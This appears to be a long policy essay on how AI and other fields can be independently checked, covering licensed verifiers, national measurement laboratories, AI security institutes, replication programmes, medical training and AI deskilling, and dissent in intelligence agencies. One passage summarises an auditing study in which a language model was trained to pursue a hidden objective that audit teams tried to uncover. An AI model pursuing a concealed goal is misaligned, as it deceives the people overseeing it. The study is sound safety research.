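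Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to the company's oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

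OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company had never fired anyone for that. They gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

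Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation, but the dismissals could affect evaluations either way. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may get less help from the people who know which records are missing. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

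### Should governments license the verifiers?

Laws could give evaluators access and standards that no single evaluator can negotiate. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on evaluators, CalMatters reports. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. A registry alone does not change who chooses and pays an evaluator. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. In Congress, a bill, the Frontier Act, would make testing a federal requirement.

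The idea of licensed verifiers goes back to *Regulatory Markets*, in which Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments set safety goals and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a technology moving as fast as AI, while private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator whose clients failed to meet the government's goals could lose its licence.

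Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes voluntary certification. Developers certified by a licensed verifier would receive partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman hopes this would separate the technical facts about safety from political decisions about what to do with them.

Scholl objects that these verifiers would repeat the failure of the rating agencies, which also had government approval. Developers would choose the quickest and cheapest verifier that met the minimum standard, and any verifier that did more would lose business. He adds that in Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, the private regulator can impose meaningful penalties without giving up the client's fees.

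The threat of losing a licence answers this objection only if the government can observe whether the goals have been met. Suppose a strict verifier's clients give wrong doses in 2% of medical answers and a lenient verifier's clients do so in 4%. If the government checks 1,000 answers from each group, it should find about 20 errors in the first and 40 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the groups apart. But suppose the goal is to prevent catastrophes, and each of the lenient verifier's clients has a 1% chance of causing one in any year. With five clients, the verifier could expect to keep its licence for about 20 years before the first catastrophe.

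If developers could not choose their verifiers, verifiers would lose the incentive to be lenient. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators did not adopt the idea. Scholl argues that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. But the Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with another kind of competition by paying auditors more for accuracy in the second year. Verifiers could compete for accuracy bonuses or a larger share of assignments.

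A central pool could pay for this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments fund one together, and according to CalMatters, Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Voluntary contributions would invite free-riding, but a 0.1% levy on an industry with $100 billion in yearly revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than all of METR's commitments.

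Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Accuracy bonuses would not fix this, because a company can submit to an accurate audit and still ignore its advice.

Accuracy bonuses also need something to compare a verifier's report with. A technician in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model is safe in general. Verifiers could instead be tested on a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the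 model and had no access to its internals or training data. A licensing body could hide such test models among verifiers' ordinary assignments and reward those who found the flaws, though a verifier that is good at finding planted flaws may still miss those that arise by accident.

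## National measurement laboratories as publicly funded checkers

The technicians in Gujarat could expose a false reading only because two accurate instruments should give nearly the same number for the same chimney. Most industrial countries have a national measurement laboratory, largely at taxpayers' expense, to make such agreement possible. It supplies:

- reference standards, such as a weight or a blood sample whose properties the laboratory has measured very accurately
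- calibration, which means comparing a customer's instrument with a standard and reporting its error
- test methods, written so that different testers get comparable results

If a national laboratory calibrates the reference weights of 50 regional laboratories, and each of those calibrates 1,000 pharmacy scales, then 50 very precise measurements support 50,000 scales. A pharmacist who doubts her scale can test it in a minute with a cheap weight.

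### Why industry wanted the government to do it

A laboratory can charge for a calibration, which is a private good, but it can't sell the agreement on what a kilogram or a volt is in the same way. A company that paid for a better standard would also improve its competitors' measurements, and its customers might not trust a maker of scales to define the kilogram.

*Measures for Progress* is the official history of the National Bureau of Standards, the first US national laboratory. Its foreword accepts that screw makers can agree on common sizes without government, but argues that in many other areas only a federal agency could secure agreement, citing the confusion before the Bureau existed. The Bureau had an interest in making this argument, but the confusion was real. A history by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Bureau is now called, mentions a complaint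 about eight different "authoritative" values for the US gallon. Electrical companies often ended up in court for lack of standards, and Americans had to send instruments abroad for calibration.

The United States already had an office of weights and measures, but NIST notes that the office had few employees and that some people disliked the idea of the federal government imposing standards on industry. Leading scientists and industrialists campaigned for a proper laboratory, and Congress created one in March 1901 with *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards*. The industrialists' campaign fits the free-riding argument, since they wanted a laboratory that none of them had built, but they may also simply have wanted taxpayers to pay for it.

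An early problem was that countries assigned slightly different voltages to the Weston cell, the reference battery laboratories used to measure voltage, so two correctly calibrated instruments could disagree. In 1910 scientists from Britain, France and Germany brought their standards to the Bureau, measured alongside its staff, and agreed on a value of 1.0183 volts at 20°C for the cell.

### How laboratories check one another

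National laboratories now make such comparisons routinely, under a mutual recognition arrangement they signed in 1999. NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* gives the arrangement's main aims as establishing how closely national standards agree and getting countries to accept one another's calibration certificates. The most important comparisons are called key comparisons.

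Suppose four countries compare their measurements of length. One country's laboratory sends a steel block, about 100 millimetres long, to each of the others in turn. Each laboratory measures the block with its own equipment and reports how many nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) longer than 100 millimetres it is. It also reports an uncertainty, a margin that should include the true value 95% of the time. No laboratory sees the others' results until all have reported.

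The organizers then calculate a reference value, commonly as a weighted average in which a laboratory with half the uncertainty of another counts four times as much. For the results below, the average is (4 × 52 + 60 + 4 × 48 + 100) ÷ 10, or 56 nanometres.

| Laboratory | Reported result | Difference from the reference value | Uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 ± 20 | −4 | ± 15 |
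| B | 60 ± 40 | +4 | ± 38 |
| C | 48 ± 20 | −8 | ± 15 |
| D | 100 ± 40 | +44 | ± 38 |

Each value in the last column is a little smaller than the uncertainty the laboratory reported because the laboratory's own result is part of the average. Laboratories A, B and C are as accurate as they claim. Laboratory D is less accurate than it claims, so it has to find the fault or report a larger uncertainty for the measurements it sells. B passes even though its result is no more precise than D's, because the comparison tests whether a laboratory is as accurate as it claims.

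The laboratories in a comparison differ in staff, equipment and funding, and they cannot copy one another. They also can't hide a bad result, because the International Bureau of Weights and Measures names the participants and publishes their results in a free database, according to its *CIPM MRA Review* (2015). By 2016 laboratories had registered almost 1,400 comparisons. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) called the programme a great success but warned that it demanded significant resources.

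### When separate laboratories are wrong together

A key comparison can't reveal an error that all the laboratories share. If all four used the same wrong figure to correct for temperature, they could agree closely on the wrong length.

Physicists have often agreed on wrong values. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared past measurements and recommended values of fundamental constants with later, better ones. They found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small, and compared this to the overconfidence psychologists find in other people's estimates. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge combined several teams' results and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 higher, four times the margin he gave.

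Teams measuring the same quantity may make the same error because they use similar equipment or the same faulty theory. They may also search hard for mistakes when a result looks odd and stop once it matches what others have found, which would make separate results agree more closely than they should. AI judges that learned from the same text have a similar problem, but physicists could eventually escape theirs by inventing a different method of measurement.

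### The battery additive that cost a director his job

A publicly funded laboratory depends on politicians rather than customers. In the early 1950s the National Bureau of Standards tested AD-X2, a powder that its maker advertised as extending the life of car batteries, and concluded that it did not work. The powder was mostly Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, according to Physics Today's *The Astin Case*.

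Many customers disagreed, which is unsurprising for a credence good. Suppose 100 drivers each put a useless powder into a weak battery and recharge it, and 40 of the batteries would have recovered from recharging alone. Those 40 drivers will be satisfied with the powder. A driver with one battery can't tell that the powder made no difference, but a laboratory can by recharging some batteries with it and some without.

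Sinclair Weeks, the new secretary of commerce, sided with the maker. According to *Acid Test*, Martin's history of the affair, Weeks saw the finding as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership at the Bureau. In March 1953 he fired its director, the physicist Allen Astin. Dozens of scientific organizations protested. On 1 May Astin defended the Bureau's work before about 500 physicists, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024). Weeks backed down, and Astin stayed until 1969. Later in 1953 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the tests and supported the Bureau.

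The Bureau survived because thousands of scientists knew its work and could judge the dispute for themselves. Civil service rules had not protected Astin. The episode is also famous because the pressure was so clumsy. If a director quietly dropped an awkward test, there would be no scandal for historians to find. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the Bureau's results had reached the general public in both the AD-X2 affair and another dispute over product testing. A cautious director might conclude from this that it is safer not to publish.

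Politicians can also weaken a laboratory through its budget. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* describes a Bureau that had plenty of money for other agencies' work while its own basic funding was "declining disastrously". Work for other agencies can keep a laboratory busy without maintaining the standards everyone else relies on.

### Estimating the return on better measurement

Two economic studies for NIST in 2000 estimated the value of reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to test their instruments. The estimated benefits were about 113 times the cost for samples used to measure sulfur in coal and oil, and about 4.5 times the cost for samples used in cholesterol tests.

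Researchers in such studies usually interview companies that use a standard about what they would have done without it, then compare the costs the companies avoided with what the laboratory spent. The companies have to guess, and they have little reason to understate the value of a service that taxpayers subsidize. NIST also chooses which programmes to study, and a programme with many satisfied users is easier to study than one that failed.

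The estimated return also depends on what would have replaced the laboratory. Suppose a standard cost the government $1 million, and 500 companies say they would each have spent $40,000 to develop their own. On those figures, the standard saved them $20 million, a return of 20 to 1. But if a trade association would have developed one standard for $1 million and shared it, the government saved the industry only $1 million. The free-riding argument implies that no association would have done this, so a study that assumes as much can't also be evidence for it. Even an accurate estimate of the return on past work would not show the return on further spending.

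### Government laboratories for AI

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies. The American one is part of NIST and was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

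| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times as much, with another £120 million promised in October 2026 |
| Access to models | Companies agreed to share details voluntarily | No legal power to demand access |
| Publication | Stopped publishing its research | Publishes some of its tests |

The American budget is smaller than what METR received in 2024. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it hired and fired one within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on AI systems.

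Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the AI industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more money. Nobody has shown that anyone altered a finding or that either director left because of one. But outsiders can't defend results that the centre doesn't publish, whereas Astin's colleagues had read his and could defend them. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make the centre harder to abolish but couldn't guarantee it a generous budget.

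AISI has more money, but it depends on foreign companies for access to the models it tests, whereas a national laboratory can weigh a kilogram without anyone's permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain US organizations. The White House withdrew its request after 17 days, and AISI could do nothing in the meantime.

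Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting skilled staff despite paying less than the private sector. AISI's most reusable product may be Inspect, a free program for testing AI models that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, which would make testing cheaper for new firms. But any flaw in Inspect would then affect everyone who uses it, so some evaluators should keep their own tools, as measurement laboratories do.

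In November AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter when he called for an international agreement. AISI is part of a government department, and this finding suited the prime minister, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a finding that embarrassed him.

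### Measuring AI without a unit

Unlike the weight of a kilogram, a model's score depends on how the evaluator asks the questions, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a test computer each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt would correctly report 30%, and one that allows five independent attempts would correctly report 83%.

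There is also no agreed quantity behind words like "dangerous". The AI Security Institute sometimes avoids this problem by comparing models with each other. In one comparison on its website, it found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. "Months behind" is easy to understand, but the difference in capability that a month represents changes with the pace of the leading developers. Measurement laboratories occasionally face a similar difficulty. According to a technical document published by the BIPM, when no reference value is appropriate, the results consist only of differences between pairs of laboratories.

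Government institutes have tried something like a key comparison. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. To distinguish these effects from real differences between models, the institutes could keep an unchanging copy of an open-weight model as a reference object. Every institute can have an identical copy of a file, which is not possible with a steel block. Each would test the model with fixed instructions, tools and numbers of attempts, and submit a score with its uncertainty before seeing the others' scores. With 100 independent tasks and a score of 30%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 9 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between two institutes would mean little.

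The questions are harder to share, because developers could then train models on them. Institutes could publish one set for practice and keep a second set secret for official tests, replacing it regularly and releasing the old questions for outsiders to examine. They would then have to keep paying people to write new questions, just as measurement laboratories have to keep paying to maintain their standards.

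Even perfect agreement on the reference model's score would show only that institutes apply the test in the same way, not that models with better scores do less harm. Testing whether they do would require recording scores before release and comparing them with later incidents, which requires incident reports from the companies as well as access to their models.

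## Replication programmes and professional colleges

National measurement laboratories repeat one another's measurements as part of their job, but most scientists have little reason to repeat anyone's work. A replication can take as long as the original study. If it succeeds, most of the credit stays with the original author, and if it fails, the replicator may face a long dispute over whether she did it properly. Neely's *NIH Issues RFI on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, now acknowledges that measures of scientific success rely heavily on publication counts and citations.

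Funders used to reinforce this preference for new work. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Lakens and others asked NWO, the Dutch research council, to pay for replications. According to Lakens (2016), the council replied that it welcomed such proposals if they had "innovative elements", such as a new method. But if a replication uses a new method and gets a different result, it is hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new method caused the difference.

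### Rerunning the analysis of 110 papers

Reproduction requires fewer resources than replication, and the Institute for Replication organizes reproductions on a large scale. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's results for 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, all from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code.

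Many of the researchers took part through "replication games", one-day events for small teams. About three weeks beforehand, each team received a shortlist of around five papers in its field and picked one. Only 3.6% of teams said they chose a paper because they doubted its main results.

Replication teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time. They then changed some of the original analytical choices, such as which people to leave out or how to measure the outcome. Of the results that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. When teams changed how the outcome was measured, only 45% did. Teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including large numbers of duplicated observations, though not every error affected a paper's conclusions. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, so the others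 probably missed some problems.

Teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper. If a day of a researcher's time costs $400, that is about $5,200 per paper. Participants took part largely because they supported open science and wanted to improve their skills. By late 2025 the institute had held 80 of these events, with more than 3,500 researchers. The free-riding argument doesn't predict that turnout, but the institute made the task unusually easy to share by choosing papers with data and code that anyone could download.

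### Testing 164 papers with new data

A reproduction can't show whether a finding was a fluke in one dataset. SCORE, a project funded by the US military research agency DARPA, used new evidence to test for such flukes. Zimmer (2026) reports that a DARPA official had wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, and that researchers needed many more replications to find out. The project began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, who analysed 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

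For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues randomly selected 1,500 candidate papers from 54 journals, but could start replicating only 198 and finish 164. Each replication needed money, equipment and a team with the right expertise. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size.

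In 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means that the share of variation explained fell from about 6% to 1%. The team tried 13 definitions of success, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%.

A failed replication gives a reader reason to be less confident in the original finding, but it does not prove the finding wrong, because the new study may have used different people or contained its own mistake. Before seeing a replication, a reader should treat a positive finding from these journals as about equally likely to be true or false.

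SCORE also tried to reproduce papers' results from the original data. Saunders reports in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that its researchers reproduced the published results exactly for 70.5% of papers in journals with data-sharing policies and 40.7% in journals without them. Journals with such policies may attract more careful authors, but requiring authors to share their files costs little compared with a replication.

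### The price of a replication

In 2016 NWO changed its position and set aside €3 million for a three-year pilot to test "cornerstone research", meaning studies that are often cited or that influence important policies, according to Editage's *Dutch organization launches world's first national fund for replication studies*. One round funded nine projects with €1 million, about €110,000 each, Erasmus University Rotterdam reports. One project examined whether young people who try e-cigarettes are more likely to start smoking tobacco within a year. The pilot accepted reanalyses of old data as well as new studies, according to the Dutch data archive DANS, so a replication with new data may cost more than the €110,000 average.

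*Replication studies in the Netherlands*, written by researchers who carried out the Dutch projects, argues that a replicator often has to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its plan. This makes the new result more useful but leaves more room to argue about why it differs from the original. In December 2025 the funder Open Science NL awarded €35 million to 45 projects, some for replications and others for research infrastructure, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025).

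NIH began paying for replications in 2024, at $50,000 per study. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* points out that only the original researchers seemed able to apply, since applicants had to supply their own protocols and materials. A contractor would work on the replication, which offers some independence. But researchers who suspect their finding is wrong are unlikely to volunteer.

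A larger NIH plan from May 2026 would let the wider research community propose what specialized centres should replicate. Outside experts would review each project, but the funded groups would nominate those experts, subject to NIH's approval (NIH, 2026).

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the targets | What one check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Replication | Mostly participants, with their time | Mostly the teams, from a shortlist | About 13 working days |
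| SCORE replications | DARPA | Chance, then feasibility | A new study or a new dataset |
| Dutch pilot | The research council | Applicants propose and the council selects | About €110,000 |
| NIH initiative of 2024 | NIH | Apparently the original researchers | $50,000 |

### Replications that are not worth their cost

Tyner and colleagues accept that nobody knows the best replication rate. Researchers who test unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and an occasional breakthrough, so a field where every finding replicated might be too cautious.

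Suppose a replication costs €110,000 and always reveals whether a finding is true, and the finding has a 50% chance of being false. If a ministry is about to spend €5 million on a programme that depends on the finding, the replication saves €2.5 million on average. If only three research teams would use the finding, and each would spend €40,000 following it up, the replication saves €60,000 on average and isn't worth doing. A $5,200 reproduction might still be worth doing, though it would catch only errors in the analysis.

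This is a reason to choose targets by their importance, as the Dutch council did. But a funder that checks only famous studies learns little about the rest of the literature, and SCORE's random selection was better for estimating how often findings fail. Testing whether AI-assisted papers are less reliable than others would also require a random sample.

### How a professional college pays for expertise

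Replication programmes rely on people who already know how to check results, and professional colleges help to train and certify them. In 1518 Henry VIII founded a college of physicians in London with the power to license doctors in the city and punish those who practised without a licence. British medical colleges now write the training curriculum for their specialties and set the examinations, while a separate regulator keeps the register of doctors. In the United States, specialty boards set the examinations.

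Suppose a college has 20,000 members who pay £400 a year and 2,000 candidates a year who pay £1,000 each to sit an examination. It receives £10 million a year. Patients benefit from its standards without paying it, but doctors can't easily free-ride because they need the qualification for a senior post. By controlling entry, the college turns part of a public benefit into something individuals will buy.

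Fees pay for examinations but not for most of the practice candidates need, which they get by doing routine work in hospitals while senior doctors correct them. Suppose a trainee's work is worth $90,000 a year to a hospital, her salary is $60,000, and supervising her takes $25,000 of senior doctors' time. The hospital gains $5,000 a year by employing her. If AI then does half her work almost for free, the rest is worth only $45,000, and the hospital loses $40,000 a year on the post. Unless someone covers that loss, the hospital will want to cut the post. Cheap automation could therefore lead to the shortage of juniors that Catalini and colleagues predict.

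### Restricted supply and lenient discipline

A college's members earn more if fewer people can join. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found in 1945 that American doctors earned about a third more than dentists, and attributed part of the gap to the difficulty of getting into medicine. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared US states with different rules on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16% without visibly reducing infant mortality.

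Entry rules can also save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that licensing American midwives in the early 20th century reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives had little formal training then, so a basic requirement could achieve a lot. A further examination for people who are already well trained would probably achieve less.

Members may also go easy on one another. In 1976 a British court convicted a doctor, Harold Shipman, of forging prescriptions for an opioid he was taking himself. The General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, sent him a warning letter and let him continue to practise. An official inquiry later estimated that he had murdered about 250 patients over his career. The council could not necessarily have foreseen this from a drug conviction, but in 2004 the inquiry criticized its handling of complaints in general as too protective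 of doctors, who at the time elected most of its members. The government has since ended those elections.

Unlike a rating agency, a college loses little by offending one member. It risks more by setting a standard that would embarrass many members at once, such as a difficult examination for doctors who qualified 20 years ago.

### Finding growths with the AI switched off

Such an examination would matter more if doctors lose skills when they use AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

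In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Whether the AI was on depended on the examination date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

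The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, which lowers the risk. Adjusting for such differences did not shrink the effect. Under the adjusted estimate, a rate of 28.4% would fall to about 21.5%.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations for the drop in detection rates. The study compared an autumn with a winter. Its researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors can be affected, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that had an unusually good autumn will probably do worse in the winter.

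The lost detections may also have been the less dangerous ones. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six, although these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

If the effect is real, it also complicates estimates of how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI would overstate the gain if using AI made them worse at working without it.

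### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test. Yuichi Mori worked on this study and the Polish one.

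| Doctors | What they looked for | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. AI raised the inexperienced doctors' rate to 39.5% while they used it, but did not help the experienced doctors. For experienced doctors, the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is still possible.

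Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some vigilance while they have access to AI and recover it afterwards. That would be better news for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month than for one that expects its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes every day.

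The Norwegian result for beginners is hard to interpret because they would have improved with practice anyway, which could hide a loss of skill, and because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All 13 doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Neither study includes anyone who learned the job with AI from the first day, and those are the people who will have to check AI systems in 20 years.

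### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

People who are never hired can't learn on the job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of US workers to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. In June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

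The 19% is a relative figure. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), reports that employment of this age group has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown by about 10% in the others. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

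Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, but the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Remote work is another possible cause. Many jobs that AI can do, such as programming, can also be done from home, where beginners can't easily watch a colleague or ask a quick question, so employers might prefer experienced staff even if AI did not exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for how suitable each occupation is for remote work. This is only partly reassuring, because statistics can't separate the two causes well when the same occupations are suited to both AI and remote work.

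The gap shrinks more once the researchers account for education, so part of what looks like an effect of AI may be a weak market for people with certain qualifications. Some of the difference between occupations also began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other studies have found similar declines in the United States and Britain in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI.

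The records also don't show how many future checkers have been lost. A junior programmer who reviews code may become an expert reviewer, but a customer service agent, whose job is also highly exposed, is less likely to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If employers want more of these workers while hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually have to compete for a shrinking supply.

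### Who could pay for replications, practice and training posts

Research funders could pay for replications of AI-assisted findings. At NIH's price of $50,000 per replication, replicating 100 randomly chosen papers whose authors relied heavily on AI and 100 whose authors did not would cost $10 million. If half of the ordinary papers replicated and only 30% of the AI-assisted ones did, this comparison would usually detect the difference. NIH could afford this, since it spends more than $40 billion a year. Replicators should receive the same fee whatever the result, like the base fee in the ERROR programme. An AI agent could first rerun each paper's code to avoid spending $50,000 on a result with an obvious programming error. A harder problem than cost is that authors may not admit how much they used AI.

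Colleges could test doctors without AI every few years, as poison centre staff already sit an exam every seven years. Members would pay through fees, and hospitals would pay for the time to practise. It would be safer to use recorded patient examinations in which experts have already marked every growth, because switching off the AI for real patients could mean missing some of their adenomas. Some recordings could include an AI that marks the wrong spot, since doctors have to know when to overrule it. Insurers that cover doctors' mistakes could offer a discount to those who pass. To keep a college from protecting its members, the regulator could set the pass mark and publish the results.

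Governments already pay for many medical training posts. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, gives teaching hospitals billions of dollars a year for them. In 1997 Congress capped the number of posts Medicare would support at most hospitals, so public money does not guarantee an adequate supply. Governments could make it a condition of funding that trainees reach their own answer before they see the AI's.

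Software and AI evaluation have no equivalent, and a levy on employers would suit them better. An employer that trains nobody would still pay, and could no longer save money by hiring people its competitors had trained. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their payroll to fund apprenticeships. The same rate on an industry payroll of $10 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough to cover the $40,000 loss on each of 1,250 training posts. Critics of the British levy complain that employers have spent much of the money on courses for existing staff, so the rules would have to reserve it for beginners and require an experienced person to review their work.

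## Organized dissent in intelligence agencies

Even a well-trained checker may keep quiet if disagreeing with colleagues could harm her career. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this for decades. Their analysts read much the same reports and can all come to share one mistaken assumption.

The best-known example comes from Israel in 1973. Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept". According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), Israeli intelligence had enough signs of an attack but failed to give the necessary warning before Egypt and Syria struck on 6 October.

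An analyst who doubted the concept had little to gain by saying so. Suppose she put the chance of war that month at 10%. Her country would have benefited from hearing it, because it could have called up reserves, but nine times out of ten she would have looked like an alarmist. The private return on dissent is low, so agencies have tried paying people to disagree. They use several overlapping terms for this:

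- Alternative analysis is any organized search for explanations or outcomes other than those the agency favours.
- Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not she believes the argument.
- A red team plays the opponent, for example by planning an attack on a base it is helping to protect.
- Competitive analysis means that two teams assess the same evidence separately and then compare their conclusions.

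### Team B and the Soviet threat

US agencies regularly produced joint estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Gerald Ford thought these estimates were too low and proposed that outsiders assess the same secret evidence. CIA Director William Colby put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) attributes the change to election-year pressure on Ford from the right wing of his party.

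The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three groups. One studied air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. Pipes's group concluded that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war.

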